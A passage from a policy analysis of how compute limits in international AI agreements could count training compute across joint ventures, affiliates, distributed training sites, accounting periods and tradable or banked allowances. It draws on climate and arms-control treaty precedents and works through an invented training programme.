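| Division by share | 6 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Lead partner | 1.2 × 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

If the limit is 10^25 FLOP per developer, all three companies exceed it under full attribution, none does under division by share, and only Company A does if it is the lead. Full attribution is harsh on Company C, which supplied only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and it counts the same compute three times in any national total. Assigning all the compute to a lead lets the partners choose whichever company has the most unused allowance.

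When a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, with the duties that follow. The consortium itself may sometimes be the provider, and the Commission assesses each case separately. Naming one organisation makes sense for duties such as writing documentation and reporting incidents. It works less well for a compute limit, because the coordinator may have supplied little or none of the compute.

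Casper and colleagues' definition treats formal partners as a single developer, so Companies A, B and C would have a combined total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It is unclear whether the definition covers informal cooperation, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed standards would still have to address crowdsourced training.

New York's frontier AI law defines a "person" more broadly. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the law, includes a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", with no requirement for a contract. This makes a threshold more effective because cooperating companies count as one. Under a limit on each developer, however, every joint venture could get its own allowance. Five companies could form ten two-member ventures and gain ten extra allowances.

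Dividing the venture's compute by share among its members' totals avoids this problem if the venture gets no allowance of its own. A large enough group of companies could still build a model of any size, so this method is safe only alongside a limit on each model. Under that limit, the model's total would stay undivided at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and every partner would be answerable for the breach.

### Companies under common control

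Dividing work within a corporate group is easier than forming a partnership. If three subsidiaries of one company each trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, each would stay under a developer limit of 10^25 FLOP, although the group had used 2.4 × 10^25.

The California and New York statutes both define an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, but neither uses the definition to add up compute. According to *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's database, affiliates matter only for deciding whether a frontier developer is "large", meaning that it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same test.

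This could leave a gap even when two subsidiaries work on the same model. Suppose each uses 6 × 10^25 operations for one joint training run. The model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, so it counts as a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person" has used or intends to use, so on a literal reading neither subsidiary passes the threshold of 10^26. California's definitions don't specify what "person" includes. In New York, the two subsidiaries could qualify as a group acting in concert.

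New York's legislature passed a test that added up a developer's spending on compute. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute "in aggregate" to train such models. As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, a later amendment replaced this test with one based on revenue. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

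A limit on developers could apply the statutes' definition of an affiliate to compute. Inspectors would then need to know who owns whom. If a large developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, New York will require a list of everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the developer, and an agreement could require a similar list. Ownership lists would not show every close relationship, since a company can depend on another's chips or money without being under its control. The rules on joint development would have to cover those cases.

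### Contractors and rented chips

Developers also pay other companies to do some of the work. The Commission regards a company as the provider if it has a model developed on its behalf and then places it on the market. Casper and colleagues also count what a developer buys from others. If a developer used 7 × 10^24 FLOP itself and paid a contractor for reinforcement learning that took another 4 × 10^24, the model's total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The contractor should log the work and name the client, but only one of the two companies should include it in a developer total.

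The responsible company is harder to identify when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service. The customer chooses the data, while the provider runs the training and often keeps the weights. The Commission decides case by case who made such a modification and regards control over the weights as an important factor. Under a limit, each customer's version would have its own model total. If 10,000 customers each used 10^20 FLOP, no version would change much, but the provider's total would rise by 10^24 FLOP.

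Companies that rent out chips don't usually decide what their customers train. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that a company that only hosts others' models is not a frontier developer under New York's law. A limit could likewise assign rented compute to the customer. Otherwise, a cloud company could exceed a developer limit without training a model of its own, while its customers declared nothing.

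For national totals, the parties also have to decide whether rented compute counts toward the state where the chips are or the state where the developer is based. Suppose a company in one country uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP on chips in another. If both states count the run, their combined total rises by 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the compute used. If the first state counts only chips on its territory and the second counts only its own companies, neither total includes the run. Location is easier to inspect, and Scher and colleagues would already require states to register the chip clusters in their jurisdiction and update the register at least every 90 days. But if compute were counted by location, companies could move training to whichever country had room under its limit, so a separate limit on models or developers would have to apply wherever the chips were.

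### Training spread over many sites

Decentralised training uses chips in several data centres to train one model. The location of the chips doesn't affect the number of operations, so the model's total is the sum of the operations at each site. If four sites each perform 3 × 10^25 operations in a run, the model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no site would exceed 10^26 under a rule that tests each one separately.

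Harned explains that one provision of a 2023 US executive order applied the 10^26 threshold only to models trained in a single data centre with a specified network speed and a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second. The order is no longer in force (DLA Piper, 2025). California's SB 1047 kept the speed and capacity figures but didn't require a single site.

Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers have a similar weakness if each company considers only its own chips. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that a customer could stay below the reporting threshold at every facility by dividing a run between them. An inspector could add up the parts if each run had an identifier, the developer had to name every facility it used, and cloud companies had to report smaller amounts of compute.

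How much this matters depends on how well decentralised training works at scale. During training, chips must constantly exchange updates to the weights, and long distances slow the exchange. Hyperdimensional argued that nearly every AI developer would benefit from progress in decentralised training, because companies could pool their data centres and avoid drawing all their power from one place. It also expressed doubt that frontier training would ever spread across millions of personal devices, and left open whether a run could combine facilities owned by different companies or different types of chip. Harned mentions DiPaCo, a Google method for distributed training, as one sign of progress. Neither source gives the compute of a completed run, and both date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what developers can do in 2026.

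Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, working in an 8-bit format at 50 per cent utilisation, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. If communication between sites caused no slowdown, 25 such clusters could reach 10^24 in about a month. At half the efficiency, they would need two months. Small sites therefore matter much more for a limit of 10^24 than for one of 10^26, because reaching 10^26 in the same time would take a hundred times as many chips.

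Their draft deals with this by treating chips as a single cluster if they share a location, have fast enough connections or are "networked to perform workloads together". Under the last criterion, the 25 sites would be one cluster of 400 chips, far above the 16 that the draft would leave unmonitored. The draft also forbids states from breaking up chip stocks to avoid monitoring. An inspector would still have to discover that the sites were cooperating, which is harder than finding one large building.

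### Accounting periods

A limit on a developer's total compute needs a time period, because a total that never resets would eventually stop the developer from training. A developer that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP a year would reach a lifetime limit of 10^25 FLOP after two years. New York's original test for large developers specified no period. That is less of a problem for a threshold than for a limit, because a developer that has passed a threshold keeps the resulting duties but can continue to train.

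The choice of period affects long runs and groups of models differently. The table shows the highest total that each of four rules produces in each of three cases, assuming each run proceeds at a steady pace.

| Case | Calendar year (FLOP) | Any twelve months (FLOP) | Year of completion (FLOP) | Lifetime of each model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 1.6 × 10^25, from October to March | 8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
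| One run of 1.5 × 10^25, from July to December of the next year | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Two separate models of 8 × 10^24, trained in the same calendar year | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 |

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, counting by calendar year misses the first two cases. A rolling twelve-month window catches the first but misses the second, the 18-month run, because the early months drop out of the total before the run ends. No annual limit can cap a model's total training compute if its developer is willing to train for long enough.

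Assigning each run to the year in which it ends catches all three cases, but only after the run is over. The developer can also affect which year a run counts toward by choosing when to finish it, and a continually updated model may never have a clear end date. Combining a lifetime total for each model with a rolling total for each developer would catch the same cases earlier. The lifetime total would show that a long run was approaching the limit, and the rolling total would add up a developer's separate models.

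The Commission already uses lifetime totals for its threshold, but a lifetime limit would discourage developers from updating old models. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer whose model had reached 9.5 × 10^24 could add only 5 × 10^23. If an important improvement needed 10^24, the developer would have to pre-train a new model, perhaps with 9 × 10^24, so the limit would increase compute use. The rolling total would discourage this switch to a new model by counting its training run in full.

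The sale of a company or a model must not remove compute from either kind of total. When one developer buys another, the buyer's rolling total should include the compute that the acquired company used over the previous twelve months. Otherwise, a group could keep compute out of its total by doing part of its training in a separate company and buying that company later. When a developer sells only a model, the model's lifetime total should go to the buyer with the weights, but the compute should stay in the seller's rolling total until twelve months after it was used.

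## Netting, offsets and tradable allowances

If a limit permits 10^25 FLOP and a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer has an unused allowance of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Netting lets a party subtract an unused allowance from a different total before comparing that total with the limit.

The allowance may come from another of the developer's own models, or from another member of its corporate group or alliance if the members share a ceiling. Unrelated parties can sell or give allowances to each other. A party can also save its own allowance for a later period (banking) or borrow from a later period's allowance. An offset gives credit for an outside activity, such as donating compute to safety researchers, and doesn't require anyone to leave an allowance unused.

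The table applies each method to a limit of 10^25 FLOP per model, with invented figures.

| Method | Model's gross total (FLOP) | Deduction (FLOP) | Net total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between one developer's models | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 unused by a smaller model | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Within a group or alliance | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 unused by another member | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Transfer between parties | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 bought | 9 × 10^24 |
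| Banking | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 saved from last year | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Borrowing | 1.8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 from next year's allowance | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Offset | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 credit for donated compute | 9 × 10^24 |

All six net totals comply, although all six models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

### The proportional-harm test

Whether netting undermines a limit depends on how harm varies with compute. Let h(C) be the expected harm from a model trained with C FLOP, and suppose the harms from different models add up:

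Total harm = h(C₁) + h(C₂) + …

If harm is proportional to compute, then h(C) = k × C for some constant k, and the total harm is k × (C₁ + C₂ + …). Moving an allowance from one party to another leaves this sum unchanged, so netting does not increase the total harm. Carbon dioxide emissions and data centres' electricity use both come close to this case. A tonne of carbon dioxide, for example, warms the climate equally whichever factory emits it.

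Danger from a single powerful model may rise faster than its compute. If the harm from a model trained with compute C is h(C) = k × C^p and p is greater than 1, one large model is more dangerous than two models trained with half as much compute each. The table compares the case where two developers use 5 × 10^24 FLOP each with the case where one uses 10^25 FLOP and the other trains nothing. It sets the harm from the large model at 1.

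| How harm rises with compute | Two models of 5 × 10^24 | One model of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (p = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| With the square (p = 2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| With the cube (p = 3) | 0.25 | 1 |
| Only above 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 1 |

If a model's harm scales with its training compute to the power p, combining n equal allowances into one model multiplies the total harm by n^(p−1). With p = 2, ten developers that pooled their allowances would create ten times the harm with the same total compute.

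Nobody knows the value of p, or whether a power law describes the danger at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the chance of losing control of AI and assumes that this chance rises with capability. In the model, some of the danger builds up for each month that a system of a given capability is in use, and some comes with each advance to a stronger system. Neither part depends directly on the industry's total compute. It is also possible that p is below 1. If the main worry is model theft, for example, two developers with separate security systems may present more risk than one. But parties who limit the compute of each model presumably believe that size matters more than the number of models.

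Netting therefore suits a limit on total activity but not a limit on the largest model. It can also undermine an agreement meant to slow the most advanced developer, even if total compute stays within the limit. In one illustration of Gan's model of research speed, quadrupling the compute for research doubles the speed. On that assumption, a developer that bought the whole allowance of an equally large rival would advance about 1.4 times as fast, although their combined compute stayed the same. Transfers would let actors that direct large amounts of compute direct more, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that these may be the only actors that policies concerned with the highest capabilities need to monitor.

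No published proposal appears to net totals against a limit on each model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories, none of which covers trading. But the review is about enforcement, so it could have left out a trading clause. Two of the eight proposals contain limits that netting would defeat. Scher and colleagues would limit each training run, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives 10^27 FLOP as an example limit, counting the compute of parent and teacher models toward a model's total. The published trading schemes apply to aggregate use instead.

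### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes tradable permits for training compute. The World Economic Forum published the article in February 2026, but the views are his own.

A regulator would first decide which training runs were high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signals of capability. It would then cap the total compute for those runs in a given period. Developers would obtain permits denominated in units of compute, at least partly through auctions, and could trade them. Independent evaluations would determine a risk multiplier for each developer, which would raise or lower the number of permits it needed. The regulator would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties.

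The multiplier changes what a declared FLOP means. If m is the multiplier and C is the compute used, the rule is:

Permits needed = m × C

Christoph doesn't give values for the multiplier m. If it were 0.6 for a developer with strong safeguards and 1.5 for one with weak safeguards, a run of 10^25 FLOP would require 6 × 10^24 permit units from the first developer and 1.5 × 10^25 from the second. The cap would then no longer fix the amount of training, because a cap of 10^26 permit units would allow about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP if every developer had the lower multiplier, but only 6.7 × 10^25 if every developer had the higher one. An inspector who saw only that a developer had used 6 × 10^24 permit units couldn't tell how large the run was, so developers would have to declare the run's compute C and the multiplier m separately.

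Trading can further increase the amount of training. If the developer with the higher multiplier gave up a 10^25 FLOP run and sold the permits, the developer with the lower multiplier could use them for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The trade would not increase total risk if the buyer is actually 2.5 times safer per FLOP and a larger run is no more dangerous per FLOP than a smaller one.

The regulator could in principle make the multiplier depend on the size of the run. If danger rose with the square of compute, it could set m = C / 10^25. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then need permits for 2.5 × 10^24. A developer that bought the same number of permits from a rival could increase its run to about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, rather than double it to 10^25, and the total danger would stay the same. To set this rate, the regulator would need to know the exponent p. If danger rose abruptly above a certain size, a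 fixed ceiling would be safer than any rate. Christoph proposes no ceiling on a single run, so a developer with enough permits could use the entire cap on one model.

The multiplier also has to be set before training, when evaluators can examine a developer's safeguards and earlier models but not the model it plans to train. If they revised the multiplier after training, the developer might lack permits for a run it had already finished.

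Trading would pass the proportional-harm test if the parties could count risk directly, because small risks very nearly add up. Two companies that each create a 1 per cent risk produce about the same total risk as one at 0.5 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting each company's existential risk to, for example, 1 per cent a month, though it doesn't suggest trading. Such a limit depends on assessors' judgement, and avoiding that dependence is one of the main reasons for counting compute.

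### A cap on inference

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a market to cut the energy that AI uses and give small, efficient companies something to sell. Their cap covers the power companies use to run models for customers. It leaves out training because they fear a cap on all FLOP would be unrealistic and harm research.

Governments would give allowances away, so that companies didn't move abroad to avoid paying for them. A company's allowance would be:

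A = O × B × C

Here O is the number of FLOP the company uses, perhaps averaged over two years, and B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator could raise to reward clean energy or lower to punish earlier violations. A company that needs E units of power per FLOP can perform A / E operations with its allowance, A. A company at the benchmark could repeat its past use. One that needed half as much power could double its past use, or sell or bank the surplus allowance.

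This is a weak cap on computation because the allowance grows with past use. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient. If it fell by 10 per cent while a company's use rose by 50 per cent, the company's allowance would still grow by 35 per cent.

They also offer a proof that trading reduces FLOP use. In their model, x is the amount of compute a company uses, k describes how quickly extra compute improves its model, and a is the cost per FLOP. Without regulation, the company chooses:

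x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If it can buy or sell allowances at a price b per FLOP, every FLOP it uses also costs it b, either in purchases or in lost sales. It then chooses:

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a and b both equal to 0.01, use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The size of the allowance doesn't appear in the second formula, so a company with an allowance of 5 units and one with 100 would both use about 7.1 units and trade the difference. The proof takes the price as given, whereas in a real market it would depend on supply and demand. If every company held 100 units, all of them would want to sell, the price would fall toward zero and use would return to 10. The reduction therefore depends on allowances being scarce, which the allocation formula doesn't guarantee.

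### Arguments for trading and the replies

The standard argument for trading is that it meets a given cap at the lowest cost. Suppose an extra 10^24 FLOP of training is worth $30 million to one developer and $10 million to another. If the second sells that much allowance to the first for $20 million, each gains $10 million and total compute stays the same. The regulator doesn't need to know what the compute is worth to either developer. Christoph adds that a market can lead to cheaper ways to comply than detailed rules that soon go out of date.

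Tradable allowances suit a cap on electricity use, but they would undermine a limit meant to hold down the size of the largest model. The highest bidder would often be the developer with the most to gain from a bigger model, so allowances would tend to go to the run that the limit was supposed to prevent. Gan, following the economist Martin Weitzman, makes the related point that any regulation fixes one outcome and lets another vary. A tradable cap fixes total compute and lets the size of the largest model vary.

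*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises a different objection, that compute is too imperfect a measure of risk to be used to decide when a risky activity may go ahead. This applies to any limit based on compute alone, but permits make the problem worse by letting a developer pay to go ahead. Christoph partly answers the objection by tying the permit price to independent evaluations and by treating permits as one of several measures, including incident reporting.

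Trading could also make an agreement easier to join. Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for audits and evaluations in countries that lack them, and Bornstein and Bedi expect sales of spare allowances to help start-ups survive. These benefits depend on how the parties hand out the allowances. Generous allocations may persuade more parties to sign, but they can also permit the use of compute that nobody would otherwise have used.

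A market in permits would be separate from the market in compute. Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three derivatives exchanges announced products for trading compute in 2026. Such contracts can protect a developer against a rise in the price of compute, but they do not permit the developer to exceed a limit.

### Surplus allowances and double counting

The *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) gave industrialised countries emission limits and let them trade part of their allowances. Centre for Science and Environment's *Briefing Kyoto* gives the example of a country that transfers one million tonnes of carbon from an allowance of 100 million. The seller's allowance falls to 99 million, and the buyer's rises by one million. A draft decision from the UNFCCC (2005), the body that administers the climate convention, specified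 that these additions and subtractions wouldn't alter the limits written into the treaty, so the original limits stayed visible beside the traded amounts.

The briefing names Russia as a country likely to have allowances to spare. Russia's emissions had fallen steeply with its economy after 1990, the base year for its limit, so it could sell allowances without cutting anything.

A compute agreement could create the same surplus. Suppose two states each have a limit of 10^26 FLOP. One is short of chips and can use only 4 × 10^25, while the other would use 1.4 × 10^26 if it could. Without trading, the second state stops at 10^26 and the two use 1.4 × 10^26 in total. If the second state buys 4 × 10^25 of unused allowance from the first, the total rises to 1.8 × 10^26. This is still under the combined limit of 2 × 10^26, but trading has increased the amount of training.

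Climate negotiators faced this problem again when countries wanted to carry surplus allowances into the next period. A UNFCCC negotiating text (2010) called for an assessment of how the carry-over would affect the scale of emission cuts. The Doha Amendment of 2012 addressed the problem directly by cancelling any part of a country's new allowance that exceeded its average emissions in 2008–2010. A compute agreement could likewise base allowances on recent use, but developers would then have a reason to use more compute before the baseline period ended.

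Article 4 of the Kyoto Protocol also allowed netting within an alliance. Countries that agreed to meet their limits jointly complied if their combined emissions stayed within the combined limit, even if some members exceeded their own shares. A European Commission proposal (2001) assigned emission levels to the European Community and each member state. If the group missed its combined target, each member became responsible for its own level. That fallback is worth copying, because without it every member could blame the others for a breach.

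Article 6 of the Paris Agreement requires countries that trade emission reductions to avoid double counting. Its main tool is the corresponding adjustment, in which the seller adds to its reported emissions the amount the buyer subtracts. The table applies this adjustment to two states with compute limits of 10^26 FLOP.

| | Gross total (FLOP) | Net total with adjustment | Net total if the seller makes no adjustment |
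|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 6 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Buyer | 1.2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Sum | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

If parties only transfer allowances among themselves, their net totals should add up to the same figure as their gross totals. If the net sum is lower, some party has subtracted an allowance that nobody gave up. This check doesn't work with offsets, because a credit for an outside activity reduces the buyer's total without raising anyone else's. It also doesn't work within a single year if parties bank or borrow allowances, so they would have to track balances from one year to the next.

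A correctly recorded transfer can still be harmful. The adjustment would balance even if the buyer in the table had used all 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on one model.

### Banking and borrowing

Article 3.13 of the Kyoto Protocol let countries save, or "bank", unused allowances for later periods. Banking is fairly safe for carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere so long that the year of emission makes little difference to eventual warming. Timing matters much more in AI. A developer with an annual limit of 10^25 FLOP that trained nothing for four years could do a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run in the fifth year, five times the largest run possible for a rival with the same limit and no banked allowances.

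Better algorithms add to the effect of saving allowances, because a developer who waits can train a more capable model with the same allowance. An agreement could make allowances expire at the end of each period, or halve them for every nine months they are saved, to match the estimated pace of algorithmic progress. With halving, 10^25 FLOP of saved allowance would permit only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP after three years.

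Parties can also build up something like a banked allowance without a formal scheme. AI Futures Project warns that a pause could leave a lot of compute unavailable for improving AI. It calls this compute "dry tinder" because AI could advance very fast once the agreement ended. Companies might also generate training data during a pause and use it later. Under an annual limit, counting the compute used to generate that data in the year it was used would leave more room for training in the later year, while counting it when training began would remove this advantage.

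In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), compute growth during a pause lets a country that secretly breaks the agreement reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the others less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains sustainable only until month 18.9. Gan models secret cheating, but a large stock of banked allowances would let a country make a similar jump legally.

Borrowing creates a further problem because the developer has the model before it repays anything. If a developer trains a model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP under an annual limit of 10^25, it can repay the excess by using only 2 × 10^24 the next year, but it still has the large model. Under the Kyoto Protocol's compliance rules, a country lost 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each tonne it emitted over its limit. A penalty like this can bring an average over several years back within a limit, but it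 cannot undo a breach of a ceiling on a single model.

### What arms treaties counted

Arms-control agreements have long had to combine unlike things in one total. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains that the total included every warhead on deployed missiles but only one for each deployed heavy bomber, even though a bomber could carry several. A side with 1,490 missile warheads and 60 bombers would have been at the limit, but if each bomber could carry ten warheads, that side could have delivered 2,090.

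New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The rule had a practical basis, since bombers didn't normally stand loaded with nuclear weapons and a count of those on board would have been close to zero. But because bombers and missile warheads counted toward the same total, a side that gave up ten missile warheads could add ten bombers, subject to a separate limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A compute agreement that gave one kind of training a low weight would create the same incentive to switch to that kind.

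Negotiators can restrict such exchanges by setting limits on individual categories within the total. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993 but never brought into force, would have capped each side at 4,250 warheads, with at most 2,160 on submarine missiles and 650 on heavy land-based missiles. A side could have shifted warheads between categories, but couldn't have concentrated them all on the weapons that worried the other side most.

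The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest precedent for a compute agreement that limits both individual models and totals. The treaty, formally the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), limited the US fleet's replacement capital ships, the largest warships, to a total of 525,000 tons. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*. The United States could therefore build up to 15 replacement battleships of the maximum size, but if it built fewer, it couldn't use the spare tonnage to exceed the limit on any one ship. Article XVIII also forbade the parties to sell or give a warship to any foreign navy, so a country couldn't strengthen an ally by passing on ships it didn't need.

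These limits depended on an agreed definition of weight. Naval Gazing (2018) quotes the treaty's "standard displacement", which included crew, weapons and ammunition but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. No ship was ever in that condition at sea, but the definition was a workable compromise between navies whose ships had to carry very different amounts of fuel. A compute agreement can leave out an activity for similar reasons, as long as every party leaves out the same one. Naval Gazing describes cheating under the treaty as extensive despite this definition, and names Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

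The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not their total tonnage, and navies went on to build many at the maximum size. The 1930 London Naval Treaty added totals and permitted a little netting by letting countries move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the receiving category's total. A similar rule for compute could let a developer with an annual limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP buy another 3 × 10^24 from a rival. The developer could use the extra allowance to train more models, but each model would still have to stay below 10^25 FLOP before any deduction.

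## One programme counted under four rules

An invented programme shows how the choices in a counting rule combine. Suppose an agreement limits each model to 10^25 FLOP. The programme's figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is 10.

The developer starts from the weights of an older model that it trained with 6.0 and never released. It uses another 4.0 to continue pre-training. A partner company uses 1.5 to run its teacher model, which took 9.0 to train, and generate private training data for the developer. The developer trains a reward model with 0.3 and then uses 2.0 for reinforcement learning, which includes running the reward model. It also uses 1.2 on branches that it abandons, 0.3 on testing the model's capabilities and 0.2 on fine-tuning that only teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.

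The table totals these items under four rules. The first counts only new training of the final model, and the second is the European Commission's cumulative rule. The third, a whole-programme rule, counts all the compute the developer and its partner used, except for safety-only work. The fourth subtracts a credit of 5.0, which the developer bought from another company, from the cumulative total.

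| Item | Compute used | New training only | Cumulative rule | Whole programme | Cumulative rule with netting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model's weights | 6.0 | – | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Continued pre-training | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Private data from the teacher | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Training the reward model | 0.3 | – | – | 0.3 | – |
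| Abandoned branches | 1.2 | – | – | 1.2 | – |
| Training the teacher | 9.0 | – | – | 9.0 | – |
| Capability evaluations | 0.3 | – | – | 0.3 | – |
| Safety-only fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Purchased credit | – | – | – | – | −5.0 |
| **Total** | **24.5** | **6.2** | **13.7** | **24.3** | **8.7** |
| Result under a limit of 10 | | Complies | Exceeds | Exceeds | Complies |

The highest declared total is almost four times the lowest, although all four come from the same records. A limit below 6.2 would prohibit the model under every rule, and a limit of 24.3 or more would permit it under every rule. At any limit in between, the result would depend on which rule was used.

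### The items that decide each result

The cumulative total is 7.5 higher than the total for new training. The older model's weights account for 6.0 of the difference and the private data for 1.5. Adding only the weights to the 6.2 for new training gives 12.2, which is over the limit, while adding only the data gives 7.7, which is under it. If an agreement counted all of the data but only a fraction of the older model's compute, the new model would comply only if that fraction were no more than about 38 per cent.

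The Commission's guidelines count the older model's training compute under two provisions. One includes the compute used to train reused weights, and the other treats a provider's further work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, whether or not the provider has released the model. An agreement with only one of these provisions would still give a total of 13.7. Under the EU threshold, the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP, whereas under a limit it would have to change its plan.

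The result could also depend on how many older models the developer started from. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest when a developer builds a model from several existing ones, for example by turning them into the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. If the older weights came from two models of 3.0 each, this rule would lower the cumulative total from 13.7 to 10.7. Erben and colleagues would also leave out reusable generated data, which would bring the total to 9.2 and reverse the result. They recognise that developers could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they recommend counting only the largest as a practical default because they see no evidence that this would become common. A limit should count both older models in full, since the developer used 6.0 to train them.

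The teacher, its data and the reward model together took 10.8, more than the whole limit. But Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists such items among those that current rules often leave out.

The whole-programme total is 10.6 higher than the cumulative total, mostly because it includes the teacher's training. Leaving out that training would lower the total to 15.3, which would not reverse the result. The total would fall to 9.3 only if an agreement left out both the teacher's training and the older weights. The exemption for safety work does not change the result under any of the four rules.

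The total of 24.3 also probably should not be compared with a limit on each model, because it covers the teacher as well as the new model, and the teacher complies by itself at 9.0. If the partner used the same teacher to help four other developers, all five developers would have to declare that 9.0. A total of this kind suits a separate, higher ceiling on whole programmes. With a ceiling of 25, for example, this programme would comply.

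Counting only the compute the developer itself used, still without the safety work, gives 13.8. This is nearly the same as the cumulative total, but it includes the abandoned branches, evaluations and reward model and leaves out the partner's data. Two developers could therefore declare almost identical totals for quite different work, so an agreement should require an itemised list as well as a total.

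The credit of 5.0 lowers the total from 13.7 to 8.7, which is under the limit of 10.0. A credit of 3.7 would have been enough to bring the total down to the limit. The programme would be over the limit if the gross total were counted instead. It would also be over if credits were capped at 10 per cent of the limit, because the developer could then subtract only 1.0 and would have to declare 12.7.

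### Why the 30 per cent margin is not enough

Because the Commission's 30 per cent margin applies to the reported figure, the lowest permissible report for a true cumulative total of 13.7 is:

13.7 / 1.3 ≈ 10.5

This is still above 10, so the margin alone does not bring the model under the limit. But if the margin were defined as 30 per cent of the true total, the developer could report 0.7 × 13.7, or about 9.6, and appear to comply.

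The margin can also reverse the result when combined with the Commission's exemption for public data, though neither would be enough alone. If the partner's data were public, the cumulative total would be 12.2, and the lowest figure that could be reported within the margin would be about 9.4.

An agreement could prevent this by applying the margin only to work that the developer is still estimating. The older model's training is over, so its 6.0 should come from measured records. With private data, the developer could then report the remaining 7.7 as about 5.9, for a total of 11.9. With public data, the lowest total it could report would be about 10.8, which is also over the limit.

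Rounding is a smaller problem. The Commission asks providers to report their compute to two significant figures, so a developer with a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would report 1.0 × 10^25, and its model would appear to be exactly at the limit. Inspectors enforcing a limit should compare the unrounded figure with it.

### Three ways of appearing to comply

The developer could declare less than 10 for this programme by using the definition as written, choosing the favourable end of an estimate or declaring a false figure. Declaring a false figure is a breach, but using the definition as written is not, even if the result defeats the agreement's purpose. Choosing the favourable end of an estimate is a breach only if the estimation rules don't allow it.

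A developer that declares 6.2 under a rule covering only new training has followed the agreement. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its intent. They look for avoision under the EU AI Act that would also make economic sense for the company. Under the heading "FLOP-gaming", they describe several ways a company might stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, including distilling a small model from a teacher above it.

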